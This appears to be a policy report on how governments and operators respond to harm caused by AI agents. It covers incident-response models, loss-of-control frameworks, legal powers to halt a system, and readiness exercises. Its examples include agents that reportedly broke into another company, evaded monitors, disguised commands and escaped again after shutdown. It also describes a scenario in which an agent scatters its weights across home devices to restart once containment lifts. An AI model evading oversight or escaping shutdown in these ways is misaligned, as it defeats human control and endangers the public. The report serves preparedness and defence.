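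Harm without an attacker is also an old problem. In-Q-Tel analyzed 169 AI incidents in 2021 and classed unauthorized decisions and user error as unintentional failures. Security teams rarely handle such failures now. If a model wrongly denies people a benefit, the staff who run the benefit program probably know better than a security team how to find and repay them.

A deeper problem is that the operator is in charge of the response but may not want the same result as the people at risk. In an ordinary break-in, the victim wants the intruder gone. An operator may want to keep using an agent that broke its limits, because the agent is valuable or because a shutdown would delay a product. The operator also holds most of the evidence and may have to pay for the damage. Cyber guidance can give the operator steps to follow, but it assumes that the operator and the people at risk want the same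 thing.

According to Wallsten and Lam, Anthropic and Microsoft, which both build AI models, told NIST that the older definitions of an incident in SP 800-61 and the federal information security statute do not fit an authorized agent that causes harm. Microsoft also wanted to extend existing frameworks, so supporting the cyber approach is consistent with wanting to change its definition of an incident.

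Another complaint is that the new guidance is for developers, while most of the organizations at risk are not developers. TechRadar's contributor points out that none of the outside victims he lists was training or evaluating an agent when it was hit. The October practices mention victims mainly as people for the operator to notify or hear from. Under Practice 2, for example, operators should create a channel for reports from affected third parties.

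This complaint is stronger against the October practices than against the cyber approach, because SP 800-61 already covers the victim of an intrusion. The guidance victims still lack is mostly specific and could fit on a page. SANS, a security training organization, asks companies whether their response plans cover a breach caused by a vendor's internal test, including whom to call, what to request from the vendor and what they owe their own customers. A page like this would have helped Hugging Face but not the Philadelphia police, who had no intrusion to respond to.

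### One canceled delivery, three other approaches

Suppose a hospital's AI scheduling agent calls a supplier and cancels the week's oxygen delivery without being asked. The agent had permission to use the phone line, so no one broke into anything. The cyber team can disable the agent's accounts, save its records and look for other copies of the agent, but the team can't supply oxygen and may not be the right group to find out why the agent made the call.

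**Insider threat programs.** Many employers have programs to catch employees who steal secrets, commit fraud or sabotage equipment. Since 2011, a presidential order has required federal agencies that use classified networks to have one. These programs are based on the assumption that a person with a valid password may be a threat. They combine computer records with information from personnel and security offices, monitor how people use their legitimate access, and divide sensitive jobs so nobody can complete one alone.

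At the hospital, such a program might have required a staff member to confirm any change to a critical supply. If the agent had asked to cancel the delivery, the supplier would have kept the order until someone approved the change. This is an advantage over the cyber team's response, which begins after the telephone call. According to Wallsten and Lam, Ericsson used the same comparison in its comments to NIST, describing AI agents as "new insiders".

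But insider programs rely heavily on understanding people. Investigators look for debts, grievances or secret contacts with a foreign government, and the threat of dismissal or prison deters many employees. An AI agent has no bank account to examine, and threats of punishment may not deter it. Unlike an employee, one agent can also become 300 overnight if its operator starts more copies. And a program inside one organization would not warn the supplier or anyone else the agent had called. The useful parts are therefore limiting access and monitoring authorized users, not searching for a motive.

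**Accident investigation.** The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates air accidents and is independent of the airlines, manufacturers and aviation regulator. It can demand records, and manufacturers lend it experts who work under its direction. It publishes a probable cause and recommends changes, but it can't fine anyone or order a repair. Federal law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages, which makes it easier for companies to be frank.

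This approach best addresses the operator's conflict of interest. An independent investigator, rather than the vendor or the hospital, would choose the questions, and could ask why the agent canceled the oxygen, whether the vendor had seen similar behavior and whether other hospitals were at risk. Aviation also collects near-miss reports well, because pilots can report confidentially to NASA, which has no power to punish them.

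But an investigation doesn't stop an incident, and a major one usually takes a year or more. By then, the hospital's vendor may have replaced the model several times. Aviation investigators also have flight recorders that survive a crash and record the same measurements on every flight, while AI companies have no standard record of what an agent did. At the workshop, Violet Turri of Carnegie Mellon University compared AI incident records with those in aviation and cybersecurity. According to NIST's summary, she found that AI records lack information about the systems involved and rely on second-hand accounts of failures. She recommended a federal database with mandatory disclosure and confidential reporting.

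In 2021 a Harvard workshop examined how to create a cyber investigation body modeled on the NTSB, according to the Belfer Center's *Learning from Cyber Incidents*. *Research Questions*, a chapter of the workshop's report, moderately supported review boards but warned of administrative costs and of companies that would withhold data for fear of liability. A developer whose own agent caused an incident would fear liability at least as much. The Cyber Safety Review Board had no power to demand records from companies that withheld them.

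Senator Edward Markey introduced a bill in September 2026 to create a five-member federal board that would investigate major cybersecurity incidents and emerging risks from AI. ExecutiveGov reported that the board would not be a regulator. It is unconfirmed whether the board could demand a developer's transcripts and model weights. Without that power, it would have the same weakness as its predecessor.

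In **all-hazards emergency management**, one organization prepares for many kinds of disaster, because people need shelter, medicine and clear instructions whatever caused the damage. Firefighters in California developed the best-known method, the Incident Command System, in the 1970s after agencies struggled to work together on large wildfires. It puts one commander in charge, or a joint command when several agencies share responsibility, and uses the same job titles everywhere so strangers can work together quickly. Federal agencies adopted a national version in 2004.

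For the hospital's patients, this is the most useful approach in the first hours. An emergency manager would count the remaining cylinders, borrow some from nearby hospitals and move patients if necessary. The manager could do all this without knowing whether an AI agent, a hacker or a clerk canceled the order. This approach also covers a gap in PPD-41, which names no lead agency when an AI agent endangers people without endangering a computer.

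But emergency management can't contain the agent. Its staff don't know which accounts to disable, and if they dealt only with the shortage, the agent could still cancel the next delivery. Disaster response also usually begins with local officials, who ask the state and then the federal government for help as the damage grows. An AI agent could cancel deliveries in 20 states in one morning, and the only company able to stop it might be in another state. The emergency manager would need a way to reach that company and a reason to expect a response.

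At least one company already treats AI failures partly as general emergencies. Google's speaker at the workshop, Jolanda Kumakaw, works in crisis response, and her job covers both the company's generative AI products and major world events that affect its platform. A single company's arrangement for its own products is weak evidence of how a public agency would perform.

### Combining the approaches

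Extending the cyber approach is the better starting point, because cyber responders have the staff and tools to stop an agent, and the approach has worked for at least one victim. But a Part B that only replaced "attacker" with "agent" would not recover the missing oxygen or prevent the operator from investigating itself. NIST could keep one life cycle and specify the points at which responders call in other specialists. For example, a responder who learns that an agent has affected a physical supply would call the emergency manager before tracing the cause. Revision 3 already lets organizations choose their own life cycle, so NIST would not need to invent a new one.

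A guide can't supply everything the other approaches depend on. NIST can recommend an independent investigation, but only Congress can give investigators the power to demand records. Aviation also relies on a regulator to decide when flights can safely resume, and no federal body has a comparable routine role for AI models. After two crashes abroad, the Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 and did not clear it to fly again until November 2020. Every plane of that type shared a design, much as every copy of an agent shares a model.

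The table shows which approach best fits each step. Most of the evidence comes from a few incidents in 2026 or from experience in other fields, and it is unconfirmed whether anyone has compared the approaches in a trial with AI agents.

| Response step | Best fit | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Limit access beforehand | Cyber, with insider threat controls | Moderate: agents misused access their operators had given them |
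| Detect, as the victim | Cyber | Mixed: Hugging Face caught its intruder, but Services Australia did not |
| Detect, as the operator | Insider threat monitoring, using cyber tools | Weak: OpenAI's agents evaded monitors, but insider methods are untested on agents |
| Classify | Cyber, with the October definition of a control incident | Weak: based on reading the definitions |
| Choose who leads | Cyber if systems are in danger; emergency management if only people or supplies are | Weak: PPD-41 covers only cyber incidents |
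| Notify | Accident investigation, with a duty on the operator | Moderate: OpenAI notified Services Australia about 12 weeks after the breach |
| Share warnings | Cyber for technical data; aviation's confidential reports for near-misses | Moderate for technical data; untested for agent behavior |
| Contain | Cyber, extended to every copy and account | Moderate: OpenAI's July shutdown missed a version of the model |
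| Limit harm outside computers | Emergency management | Weak for AI: long experience with other disasters |
| Investigate | Accident investigation | Moderate: OpenAI set the limits of the outside study |
| Restart | Cyber checks, with an outside decision as in aviation | Weak: agents escaped again after OpenAI resumed tests, but no outside body has been tried |

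## Responding when the developer cannot contain the system

There is no public record of an AI system that its developer could not eventually stop. Even after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI eventually shut down every known version of the model family involved. Plans for a worse case therefore rest on scenarios and comparisons with other emergencies. Such plans matter because, during the event, officials would have little time to work out what they could legally order a data center to do.

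### Gruetzemacher's framework

When a developer cannot contain an AI system, researchers call the event a loss of control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, May 2026) provides the most detailed scheme for matching responses to different cases. It uses the definition from the 2026 International AI Safety Report, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible.

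If regaining control is impossible, a response plan is no use, and only earlier preparation can help. For example, power plants could keep a physical shutdown switch that no software can override, and robots could be built to stop working unless a computer under human control regularly renews their permission to operate. Gruetzemacher hopes that such measures would make regaining control possible, though very costly, in some cases where it would otherwise be impossible.

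Gruetzemacher divides the costly cases into accidental and adversarial. In accidental cases, people lose control because of how systems interact, such as when trading agents react to each other faster than people can intervene. In adversarial cases, an AI system deliberately works against the people trying to control it.

Either kind can fall into one of three severity classes, which depend on how much infrastructure responders would have to restrict.

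| Class | Scale of containment | Accidental case | Adversarial case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most one data center | Automatic kill switches, sandboxes, human checkpoints | Closer monitoring, isolating selected systems, using other AI against the system |
| 1 | Serious limits on critical infrastructure | Shutdowns ordered by regulators, splitting up national networks, emergency limits on computing | Cutting networks, denying the system computing power, joint action with other countries |
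| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries | Shutting down power and production, despite catastrophic damage |

The measures target what an AI system needs to keep running: data centers, networks, robots, factories and electricity. Gruetzemacher lists these targets roughly by how much damage shutting them down would do, and ranks electricity as the most damaging.

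Class 0 fits the definition poorly because it includes incidents that a developer can easily stop without help, which are hardly "extremely costly" to control. One of Gruetzemacher's examples is an agent that spreads malware from a data center until staff detect it and shut it down, which resembles what OpenAI's agents did two months later. Class 0 mostly involves ordinary containment by the operator, and the framework adds more measures for the two higher classes.

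### Circuit breakers and escalation

Gruetzemacher recommends preset circuit breakers for accidental cases. Stock exchanges already use them to pause trading automatically when prices fall too far. Nuclear reactors and power grids have similar mechanisms.

Suppose 40 hospitals use purchasing agents, and a rumor of an oxygen shortage makes the agents bid against each other. The agents treat each other's large orders as evidence that the shortage is real, and within minutes they have ordered a year's supply. A rule could block all automatic orders once they reach ten times the normal volume. This would end the spiral because the agents could no longer react to each other, and staff could restart them after correcting the false information. Nobody would have to make a decision in the first few minutes, and if the alarm were false, the hospitals would have to order by telephone for an hour.

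An adversarial system might learn the limit that trips the circuit breaker and stay just below it, or pause its activity until staff reset the breaker. Gruetzemacher therefore recommends a series of increasingly severe measures, with more senior officials authorizing each successive step. Officials would keep each measure in place until they had verified that the threat was gone. The idea comes from the escalation ladders of nuclear strategy, but here it is meant to keep the response proportionate rather than to signal to an enemy.

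Circuit breakers are politically easier to introduce than escalation because they resemble existing safety devices. Escalation requires governments to decide in advance who may cut off a network or a power supply. Gruetzemacher generally advises against automatic breakers for Class 2 because a false alarm could cut off electricity to millions of people.

The choice between the two methods depends on the kind of case, and Gruetzemacher leaves the problem of telling the two kinds apart to future work. The July attack had features of both. Nobody had planned for the agents to work together, but some of them disguised their commands. A cautious rule would be to trip the breaker first, since that is easy to reverse, and keep it from resetting until investigators have looked for signs of deliberate evasion.

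### Why containment can leave responders where they started

Like the intruder's program in the payroll example, an AI system that responders contain but do not eradicate can start again when they lift the containment. This could happen on a national scale.

Gruetzemacher describes a scenario in which an agent, before anyone cuts it off, splits its weights among many home computers and phones and leaves behind a small program that monitors the news. Officials shut down networks, and the agent stops. When the program finds reports that service is returning, it reassembles the model and starts it. The country has gone through the disruption of a shutdown and still faces much the same threat, except that the agent may have learned from its failed attempt.

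This scenario is speculative. The agent would need passwords for many devices, and Gruetzemacher acknowledges that a model spread across them might run very slowly. But even without such planning, the agent may start again if officials cut power to a data center and later restore it without deleting the agent's files and scheduled jobs.

Eradication may be easy after an accidental case, since disabling the channel through which the systems influenced each other could be enough. For adversarial cases, Gruetzemacher discusses replacing the affected equipment or leaving some networks disconnected indefinitely, both of which would be very expensive. Another idea, from Michael Vermeer of the research organization RAND, is to build an AI system that hunts down the escaped one. Such a system is hypothetical and would probably need as much freedom to act as its target, which could create a second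 control problem.

A more practical suggestion is to restart computers in a restricted "safe mode" while staff check them. But thorough checks take time, and the damage from the shutdown grows until staff finish them.

### How the RAND and Apollo plans differ

RAND published two papers on the subject in 2025. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. They also warned that firewalls and malware detection may not be enough, and that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices. Gruetzemacher writes that the other paper, by Boudreaux and colleagues, argued for response planning and outlined how to begin, focusing on the institutions and governance it would require.

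Apollo Research's loss of control playbook, *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), focuses more on the conditions that make an emergency possible. It rates 12 scenarios from earlier literature by severity (how many people an event affects and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to stop the harm). It then derives three degrees of loss of control from these ratings. A "deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. A "bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. A "strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

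| Framework | Definition | Trigger for a response | Who acts | Main recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gruetzemacher | AI outside anyone's control, with control extremely costly or impossible to regain | Harm comparable to the damage containment would do | Developers, then increasingly senior officials | Circuit breakers, escalation and resilient infrastructure |
| Somani and colleagues | Human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with potentially catastrophic results | None agreed; governments and developers should set criteria | Developers, governments and AI safety institutes | Escalation procedures and fast, flexible containment |
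| Stix and colleagues | Three degrees, based on severity and persistence | No single trigger | Policymakers and organizations that deploy AI | Limits on where AI works and what it can reach and do, plus emergency plans that are easy to carry out |

Whether the July attack counts as a loss of control depends on the definition. Under Gruetzemacher's, it would not, because OpenAI regained control without extreme cost. On Apollo's scale, it would probably be a deviation. Under RAND's, it would count only if the agents could have caused a catastrophe. A government that uses the narrowest definition may wait too long to prepare for a shutdown. A very broad definition would produce false emergencies, and Stix and colleagues warn that "crying wolf" could make people dismiss the real danger.

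Apollo's scale is probably the most useful for planning, because it covers both small and large incidents. But responders can't measure persistence until they have tried to stop the system. A simpler trigger would be that the system is still running after the developer has tried every shutdown method it has, or that a copy is running somewhere the developer can't reach. Officials could check either fact without knowing what the system intended.

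Stix and colleagues doubt that giving AI the right goals would remove the need for such plans. They argue that ordinary malfunctions could still cause a loss of control once AI systems had enough access to critical services. Their argument is theoretical and includes no estimate of how likely such an event is.

### What federal law permits

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) examines which agency would be responsible if an unreleased model copied itself to rented cloud computers, and what legal powers that agency would need to stop the model. In the paper's trial assessment, some loss of control scenarios required 12 of the 13 government capabilities rated, with no substitute for any of the 12. If that assessment is right, lacking any one of them could defeat the whole response. The numbers are only illustrative, because the researchers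 assigned the ratings themselves and rated each capability at most twice.

Suppose the copy is in a Virginia data center, on an account the agent opened under a false name. The agent is using it to attack hospitals, and the developer has no access to the account. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) states that shutting down an AI system is fairly simple technically if the system is confined to data centers. The remaining problem is who can require the cloud provider to shut down the copy.

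Officials could first ask the hosting provider to suspend the account running the agent. A provider's contract normally allows it to suspend an account opened under a false name or used for attacks, and few companies would want to keep hosting the agent. Officials might need to compel the provider if it doubts the evidence, or if the only reliable way to stop the agent would also cut off thousands of paying customers.

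No American AI law can compel a halt to a running system. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed 40 laws, standards and corporate policies on AI from several countries and found that none of the American ones gives anyone that power. The June 2026 executive order on AI security doesn't say who could order a halt. Officials would have to rely on older laws written for other emergencies.

**CISA's emergency directives** are clearly binding, but only on federal civilian agencies. When a serious threat endangers federal information systems, the Department of Homeland Security, acting through CISA, can order these agencies to protect them. In January 2024, CISA gave agencies about two days to disconnect Ivanti remote-access products. Directives can also cover systems that contractors run for an agency. A directive could make the agencies stop using the Virginia data center, but it could not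 make the provider stop serving a private customer. CISA has no authority over military, intelligence and other national security systems.

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close wire communication facilities, including privately owned ones, after proclaiming a war or threat of war. The president can close radio stations in a wider range of emergencies, including a public disaster. A government lawyer could argue that a data center is a wire facility because it sends data over cables. The provider could reply that its main business is computing, and that an accident with an American company's model is not a threat of war. Disconnecting the data center would stop the agent from attacking anyone else, but the agent would keep running inside it.

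The main emergency economic law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, applies to unusual and extraordinary threats that come wholly or largely from abroad. After declaring a national emergency, the president may block transactions and property in which a foreign country or person has an interest. This power could help if a foreign company had rented the computers running the system. The law fits poorly if an American model is running in an American building and no foreigner is involved.

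Export controls have already stopped an AI service once, when Anthropic withdrew two models in June 2026. The Commerce Department had barred only foreign nationals from using them, but Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, as Perez recounts. An order can therefore work quickly when the developer complies. But the episode is a weak precedent because the government did not publish the directive or state its legal basis. The directive also restricted who could use a service, and the agent in Virginia needs no users.

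The **Defense Production Act** lets the president put defense orders ahead of other business and allocate materials, services and facilities for national defense. The government could argue that this lets it allocate the data center's computers to other work, which would push the agent off them. Opponents could respond that Congress wrote the law to obtain supplies, not to shut down operations. Even President Biden's use of the act in 2023 to require reports from AI developers was disputed. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) presents the critics' view that this stretched a law about critical materials, and argues that broad control over models would need new legislation. The act's main powers expire unless Congress periodically renews them, and whether they are in force in December 2026 is unconfirmed.

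Disaster law would help the hospitals but not stop the agent. Under the Stafford Act, the president can declare an emergency, send federal help and pay for much of the response, but cannot close a private business. Some governors might have that power under state law, and many closed businesses during the COVID-19 pandemic. Virginia's governor might be able to act where a federal official could not, but an order from Virginia would not apply to a second copy of the agent in Oregon.

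The president probably couldn't fill the gap by executive order. In 1952, the Supreme Court blocked President Truman's seizure of the country's steel mills during the Korean War because Congress had not authorized it.

The remaining option is to go to court, where a judge can approve a warrant to seize computers that hold evidence of a crime, sometimes within hours. Perez notes that courts have also authorized the takedown of malicious networks. This is probably the strongest legal route in the Virginia case, but the main anti-hacking law punishes people who act knowingly or intentionally, and there may be no such person. Prosecutors could cite the hospital attacks as a suspected crime while the cause was unknown, but that argument would weaken once investigators established that nobody had directed the agent.

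Other industries have clearer rules. The Federal Aviation Administration could ground the Boeing 737 MAX by its own order, before investigators had established the cause of the crashes, because Congress had given it that power. But a workplace safety inspector who finds an imminent danger has to wait for the Secretary of Labor to ask a court to close the plant.

The AI Kill Switch Act would create an explicit federal power for AI. Perez proposes an emergency power aimed at infrastructure such as cloud providers, combined with a duty on companies to keep their systems stoppable. The duty matters because legal authority to order a shutdown would achieve little if no one could carry out the order. Perez had two language models classify 1,213 reported incidents of harm from AI. In cases involving AI agents where nobody stopped the system, people usually lacked the technical means to do so. Language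 models can misclassify cases, however, and reported incidents are not a representative sample. It is also unclear whether officials could act fast enough even with clear authority.

### The damage of a mistaken shutdown

A data center that hosts an escaped agent may also host a hospital's patient records or a city's emergency telephone system. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that unplugging a whole data center would harm unrelated users and discusses disconnecting particular chips or servers instead. This would be much less disruptive, but responders would have to know which machines the agent is using.

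Even a justified shutdown can cause a disaster if nobody plans what happens next. In July 2013, a locomotive caught fire on a parked oil train above the town of Lac-Mégantic in Quebec. Firefighters shut the engine down, as railway instructions directed. Without the engine, the air brakes slowly lost pressure, and the train rolled into the town and exploded, killing 47 people. An AI agent that runs a city's water pumps could pose a similar problem, because the pumps would need another controller before the agent was switched off. The order that grounded the 737 MAX accounted for the danger of an abrupt shutdown by letting planes already in the air continue to their next planned landing.

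Gruetzemacher suggests taking a containment measure when the incident's damage would be about as great as the measure's own. Officials would also have to allow for the chance that the alarm is false. Let *p* be the probability that the alarm is real, *q* the probability that the shutdown would work, *L* the damage it would then prevent and *C* the damage the shutdown itself would do. On average, the shutdown is worthwhile if

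*p* × *q* × *L* > *C*.

Different kinds of shutdown should require different standards of proof. Suppose closing a group of data centers would cost $1 billion and could prevent $20 billion in damage. If the shutdown were certain to work, officials should order it even if there were only a 6% chance that the alarm was real. If copies of the system elsewhere meant the shutdown had only a 50% chance of working, officials would need to be more than 10% sure that the alarm was real. Suspending a single account might cost $10,000, so much weaker evidence would justify it. These figures are invented to illustrate the point. In a real emergency, officials would have only rough guesses for the cost of a shutdown, the damage it could prevent, the chance that it would work, and the chance that the alarm was real. The calculation also treats deaths as if they were money.

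Gruetzemacher wants officials to have extremely high confidence that the threat is real before they take Class 2 measures, but concedes that they may not be able to get it quickly. Perez points out that an AI system can corrupt the information used to decide whether to stop it. A hostile government might also fake signs of an escaped agent to trick the United States into shutting down its own networks, so officials would need evidence from more than one independent source.

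The order's scope affects whether it will survive in court. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the Interior Department banned deepwater drilling for six months. A judge blocked the ban because the department had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The department then issued a second ban with the same effect. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt, according to Perez. An order to close every data center that uses a developer's models could face the same objection. An order that named a specific account, gave reasons and set conditions for restarting would be easier to defend.

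It is also unclear who would be liable for wrongly stopping an AI system, a question that Perez found AI laws leave open. A cloud provider that disconnected customers at the government's request could face lawsuits from them, so it has reason to demand a formal order first, which would delay the response. Congress could protect providers from liability when they follow a written federal request in good faith, and could compensate customers if the alarm proved false.

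Preparing for a shutdown would reduce the damage it causes and make the decision easier. Gruetzemacher argues that leaders are more likely to act if they know the country can cope, and prioritizes supplies of food, medicine and electricity. A cloud provider could keep a list of customers that run life-critical services, host those services separately from large AI workloads, and check that they have backups elsewhere.

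## Exercises and tests of readiness

Officials can use a tabletop exercise to practice decisions such as whether to shut down a data center. The people who would handle a real emergency meet to talk through an invented one, without touching a live system. A facilitator describes the opening situation, asks the players what they would do, and adds new facts as the exercise goes on. Observers take notes, and the organizers then list the weak points and ask someone to fix each one.

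Suppose CISA, the FBI, an AI developer and a freight company run an exercise in which the developer's agent breaks into the freight company's systems. The facilitator announces that it is 11 p.m. on a Saturday and the developer has just found the agent's login in its records. The developer's engineer says she would call the freight company's security team, but she only has the sales desk's number. Later, the FBI player asks for the agent's transcripts, and the developer's lawyer wants a week to review them. The CISA player has been counting on the FBI to pass the transcripts along, but the FBI player isn't sure that is allowed. In an afternoon, the players have found problems that could delay the response to a real incident by days.

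A tabletop exercise works well for checking whether people know their roles and whether their plans contradict each other. It is a poor test of speed or skill, because players only have to say they would stop every copy of a model, not do it. In July 2026, OpenAI's staff reported a complete shutdown but had missed a version of the model. In a tabletop exercise, a facilitator would probably have accepted their answer. To catch that kind of mistake, an organization needs a drill in which staff stop real software on a test network while someone times them.

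### CISA's two exercises

CISA held its first AI tabletop exercise on 13 June 2024 at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia. CISA described it as the federal government's first exercise with private companies on responding to AI security incidents. The four-hour exercise included more than 50 experts from companies including OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia and Amazon Web Services, and from the FBI, the NSA and the Defense and Justice departments.

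Washington Technology's *CISA conducts AI-driven cyber tabletop exercise with government and industry* (2024) describes a scenario in which hackers got past a customized AI agent defending an organization's email system. The exercise had three parts, and the organizers kept some of the government players out until the last one to see how companies would work with people who joined after an incident had begun. This was realistic, since agencies often join a response after the companies involved have made their first decisions.

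Few of the lessons from the exercise are public. Clayton Romans, an official at CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, said it helped CISA and the companies work out whom to contact at each other's organizations, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). CISA has since lost many of its AI specialists, so the contacts from 2024 are probably no longer reliable. Whether OpenAI used any of those contacts in July 2026 is unconfirmed.

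The data company Scale AI hosted the second exercise. Participants, including infrastructure operators that were adding AI to their operations, tested a draft of CISA's AI collaboration playbook. CISA says about 150 specialists took part in the two exercises. Its page, *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, lists only the first exercise's scenario, and the second scenario is unconfirmed.

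The first scenario would count as a cybersecurity incident under today's definitions but not a control incident, because hackers caused it. The players therefore did not have to decide whether to trust the company that ran the attacking software or how to stop copies of it.

### Plans for another federal exercise

Acting federal security chief Michael Duffy said on 14 October 2026 that the council of federal security chiefs is preparing its second government-wide tabletop exercise, according to MeriTalk. The date and scenario are unconfirmed. Duffy mentioned the exercise as part of the council's work on resilience and listed AI separately, as something to build into cybersecurity tools, so the scenario may not involve an AI agent. If it does, the council could use the exercise to settle whether a security chief may disconnect an AI system before consulting the chief AI officer.

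It is unconfirmed whether any federal agency has held an exercise on a control incident. CISA could create one by adapting its 2024 exercise. The organizers would keep the victim and the agencies out of the room until the developer's players decided to call them, and would record how long that took. They would also hide whether a thief or the developer's own agent was responsible, since real responders may not know at first. A lawyer should play the developer's lawyer, because an engineer might be too willing to share information.

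### Preparing for more than one scenario

Each exercise tests one scenario, and the real event will probably be different. Pandemic flu topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the country's preparations did not account for people spreading COVID-19 without symptoms. In August 2026, Mengesha and colleagues used this example to argue that governments should plan around capabilities, meaning things they can do in many crises. They define a capability as an action and a target, such as containing a deployed AI system.

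The method starts with four threats: loss of control, concentration of power, AI-enabled biological attacks, and AI-enabled cyberattacks. It then varies each threat using three either-or questions, which for cyberattacks include whether anyone intended the outcome. This gives eight combinations per threat, which makes it harder for planners to fill the list with the danger they already worry about. By comparison, 12 of the 15 scenarios in an older American planning set were about terrorism.

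For each scenario, the researchers ask whether the government would need a capability, whether it could improvise that capability in time, and whether anything else could replace it. They then rate how much the capability would help and how much damage using it would do.

In the researchers' trial, the gap between what a crisis required and what a government could improvise was 62% for loss of control and 57% for concentration of power, but only 38% for biological threats and 36% for cyber threats, where existing agencies could handle more of the response. Mobilizing institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most ways of setting priorities. The researchers therefore recommend naming a lead institution for each type of crisis in advance, which costs little.

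The ranking changed when the count was limited to capabilities that could decide the outcome without severe side effects. Mobilizing institutions then qualified in 4% of scenarios, while containing a deployed system qualified in 32%, the highest share of any capability. A government that had named a lead agency but could not stop a running system would still lack the capability that most often met this standard.

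These percentages can't show how ready the United States is, because the team had time to rate only 13 of its 65 capabilities and assumed a generally competent government without checking what any real government has. The trial is better evidence that the method is workable than that its rankings are right.

### Choosing what to pay for first

In *AI Security Priorities* (July 2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked leaders in industry, government and civil society which AI security work mattered most and which gave the best return for its cost. The paper drew on interviews and a workshop, with more than 20 people contributing.

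The experts ranked information and incident sharing second in importance, behind a national strategy to deter foreign governments from stealing or sabotaging AI, and sixth in cost-effectiveness. They ranked incident response frameworks and playbooks third in cost-effectiveness but outside the top ten in importance. Playbooks may have ranked higher in cost-effectiveness because they are fairly cheap to write, while a trusted sharing system requires contracts, staff and years of cooperation. The federal record fits this explanation, since CISA published its AI playbook in January 2025 and the AI-ISAC's launch is still unconfirmed.

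A ranking by a small group is only informed opinion, and it doesn't show how far apart the items were. The paper also has a conflict of interest, because three authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI developers, and Irregular's researchers helped design the interviews and the workshop. Specifications for high-level security testing ranked second in cost-effectiveness. The paper discloses the conflict, and the research organization RAND had independent reviewers look for bias. The results on sharing and playbooks are less suspect, because the disclosure does not list them among the recommendations that could bring Irregular business.

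### Comparing countries

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, published in November 2026, compares how well 24 countries have prepared for risks from advanced AI. Its researchers used public documents to answer 130 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a country has an official channel for reporting AI incidents. They combined the answers into grades on 22 indicators and call a country's arrangements "relatively stable" if the country earns one of the top two of five grades.

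About 40% of the countries had stable arrangements for incident response. Only seven had them for sharing risk information across borders and holding joint exercises, and only six for reporting incidents and near-misses, compared with 16 for writing standards.

The United States is one of the 24 countries compared, but the comparison does not score or rank countries overall. The US grades on the individual indicators are unconfirmed.

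Even a high grade would be weak evidence of how the federal government would handle a control incident. To reach the top two grades for incident response, a country needs an emergency plan that covers AI, at least one exercise or real response since 2024, and some further arrangement, such as coordination between agencies. CISA's 2024 exercises could count, although the first was about outside hackers and an exercise counts even if the participants perform badly. State laws can also count, so California's SB 53 could improve the American grade for incident reporting even though reports under it go to a state office.

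The study favors countries that publish more, because it relied on public documents and the researchers answered "no" when they found no evidence. Most of its writing group came from Beijing institutions, so any comparison between China and the United States needs care, though others can check the grades against the published criteria. The evidence stops at 31 August 2026, before the October practices and the creation of the Super Intelligence Force.

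### A short readiness test

A better test would measure what happens when someone tries to use the system. The table lists seven checks, each with a result an outsider could observe, and includes an assessment of the federal government based on public evidence as of December 2026. The 24-hour limit comes from Ortega's proposal for reporting incidents. The other time limits are suggested starting points.

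| Check | Result needed to pass | Verdict | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact point at all hours | Someone who can start a response answers an unannounced call at 3 a.m. on a Sunday within 15 minutes | Cannot be judged | CISA publishes a telephone number; a test call about an AI agent is unconfirmed |
| Named lead agency | A public document names who leads for every kind of control incident | Fail | PPD-41 names leads only for cyber incidents |
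| Handover of evidence | Investigators receive a practice run's logs, transcripts and model version, and confirm within a day that they are complete | Cannot be judged | The 2024 exercises covered information sharing; a practice handover is unconfirmed |
| Time from detection to notice | Agencies record both times for every reported incident, and the gap is under 24 hours | Cannot be judged | OpenAI gave no date for its first contact with US authorities about the July attack |
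| Time from detection to shutdown | An agency stops every copy of its own test agent within an hour, and an outside check finds none running | Cannot be judged | Federal times are unconfirmed |
| Power to order a stop | Officials can cite a law that clearly lets them halt an AI system in a private data center | Fail | CISA's directives bind only civilian agencies, and older emergency laws fit poorly |
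| Exercise of a control incident | An agency publishes the date, the participants and the weaknesses it found | Cannot be judged | No such exercise is confirmed |

The government passes none of the seven tests on public evidence, but five of those results reflect missing information. Agencies may have practiced a handover or timed a shutdown without announcing it. Secrecy is a weaker excuse for not publicly identifying the lead agency, because a developer with an emergency has to know whom to call.

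The White House could fix the lead agency problem with a short directive, but Congress would probably have to fix the other failure. In the meantime, government lawyers could draft the warrant applications and requests to cloud companies they would use in an emergency. Having these drafts ready could save hours, though it wouldn't be enough to pass the check.

Some of the checks take little effort. The first requires one telephone call. The caller should ask about an agent that has entered another company's network, because a question about ordinary malware would not show whether staff recognize a control incident. To test the handover, a developer could use a harmless run that contains no customer data, and CAISSI's staff could then look for gaps like those in the July transcripts.

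For the shutdown check, the organizers should hide an extra copy of the agent on a second account without telling the staff who have to stop it. Otherwise the drill measures only how quickly people can stop the copies they already know about. One fast result could be luck, so an agency should repeat the drill with different staff, including a night shift, and record its slowest time as well as its typical one.

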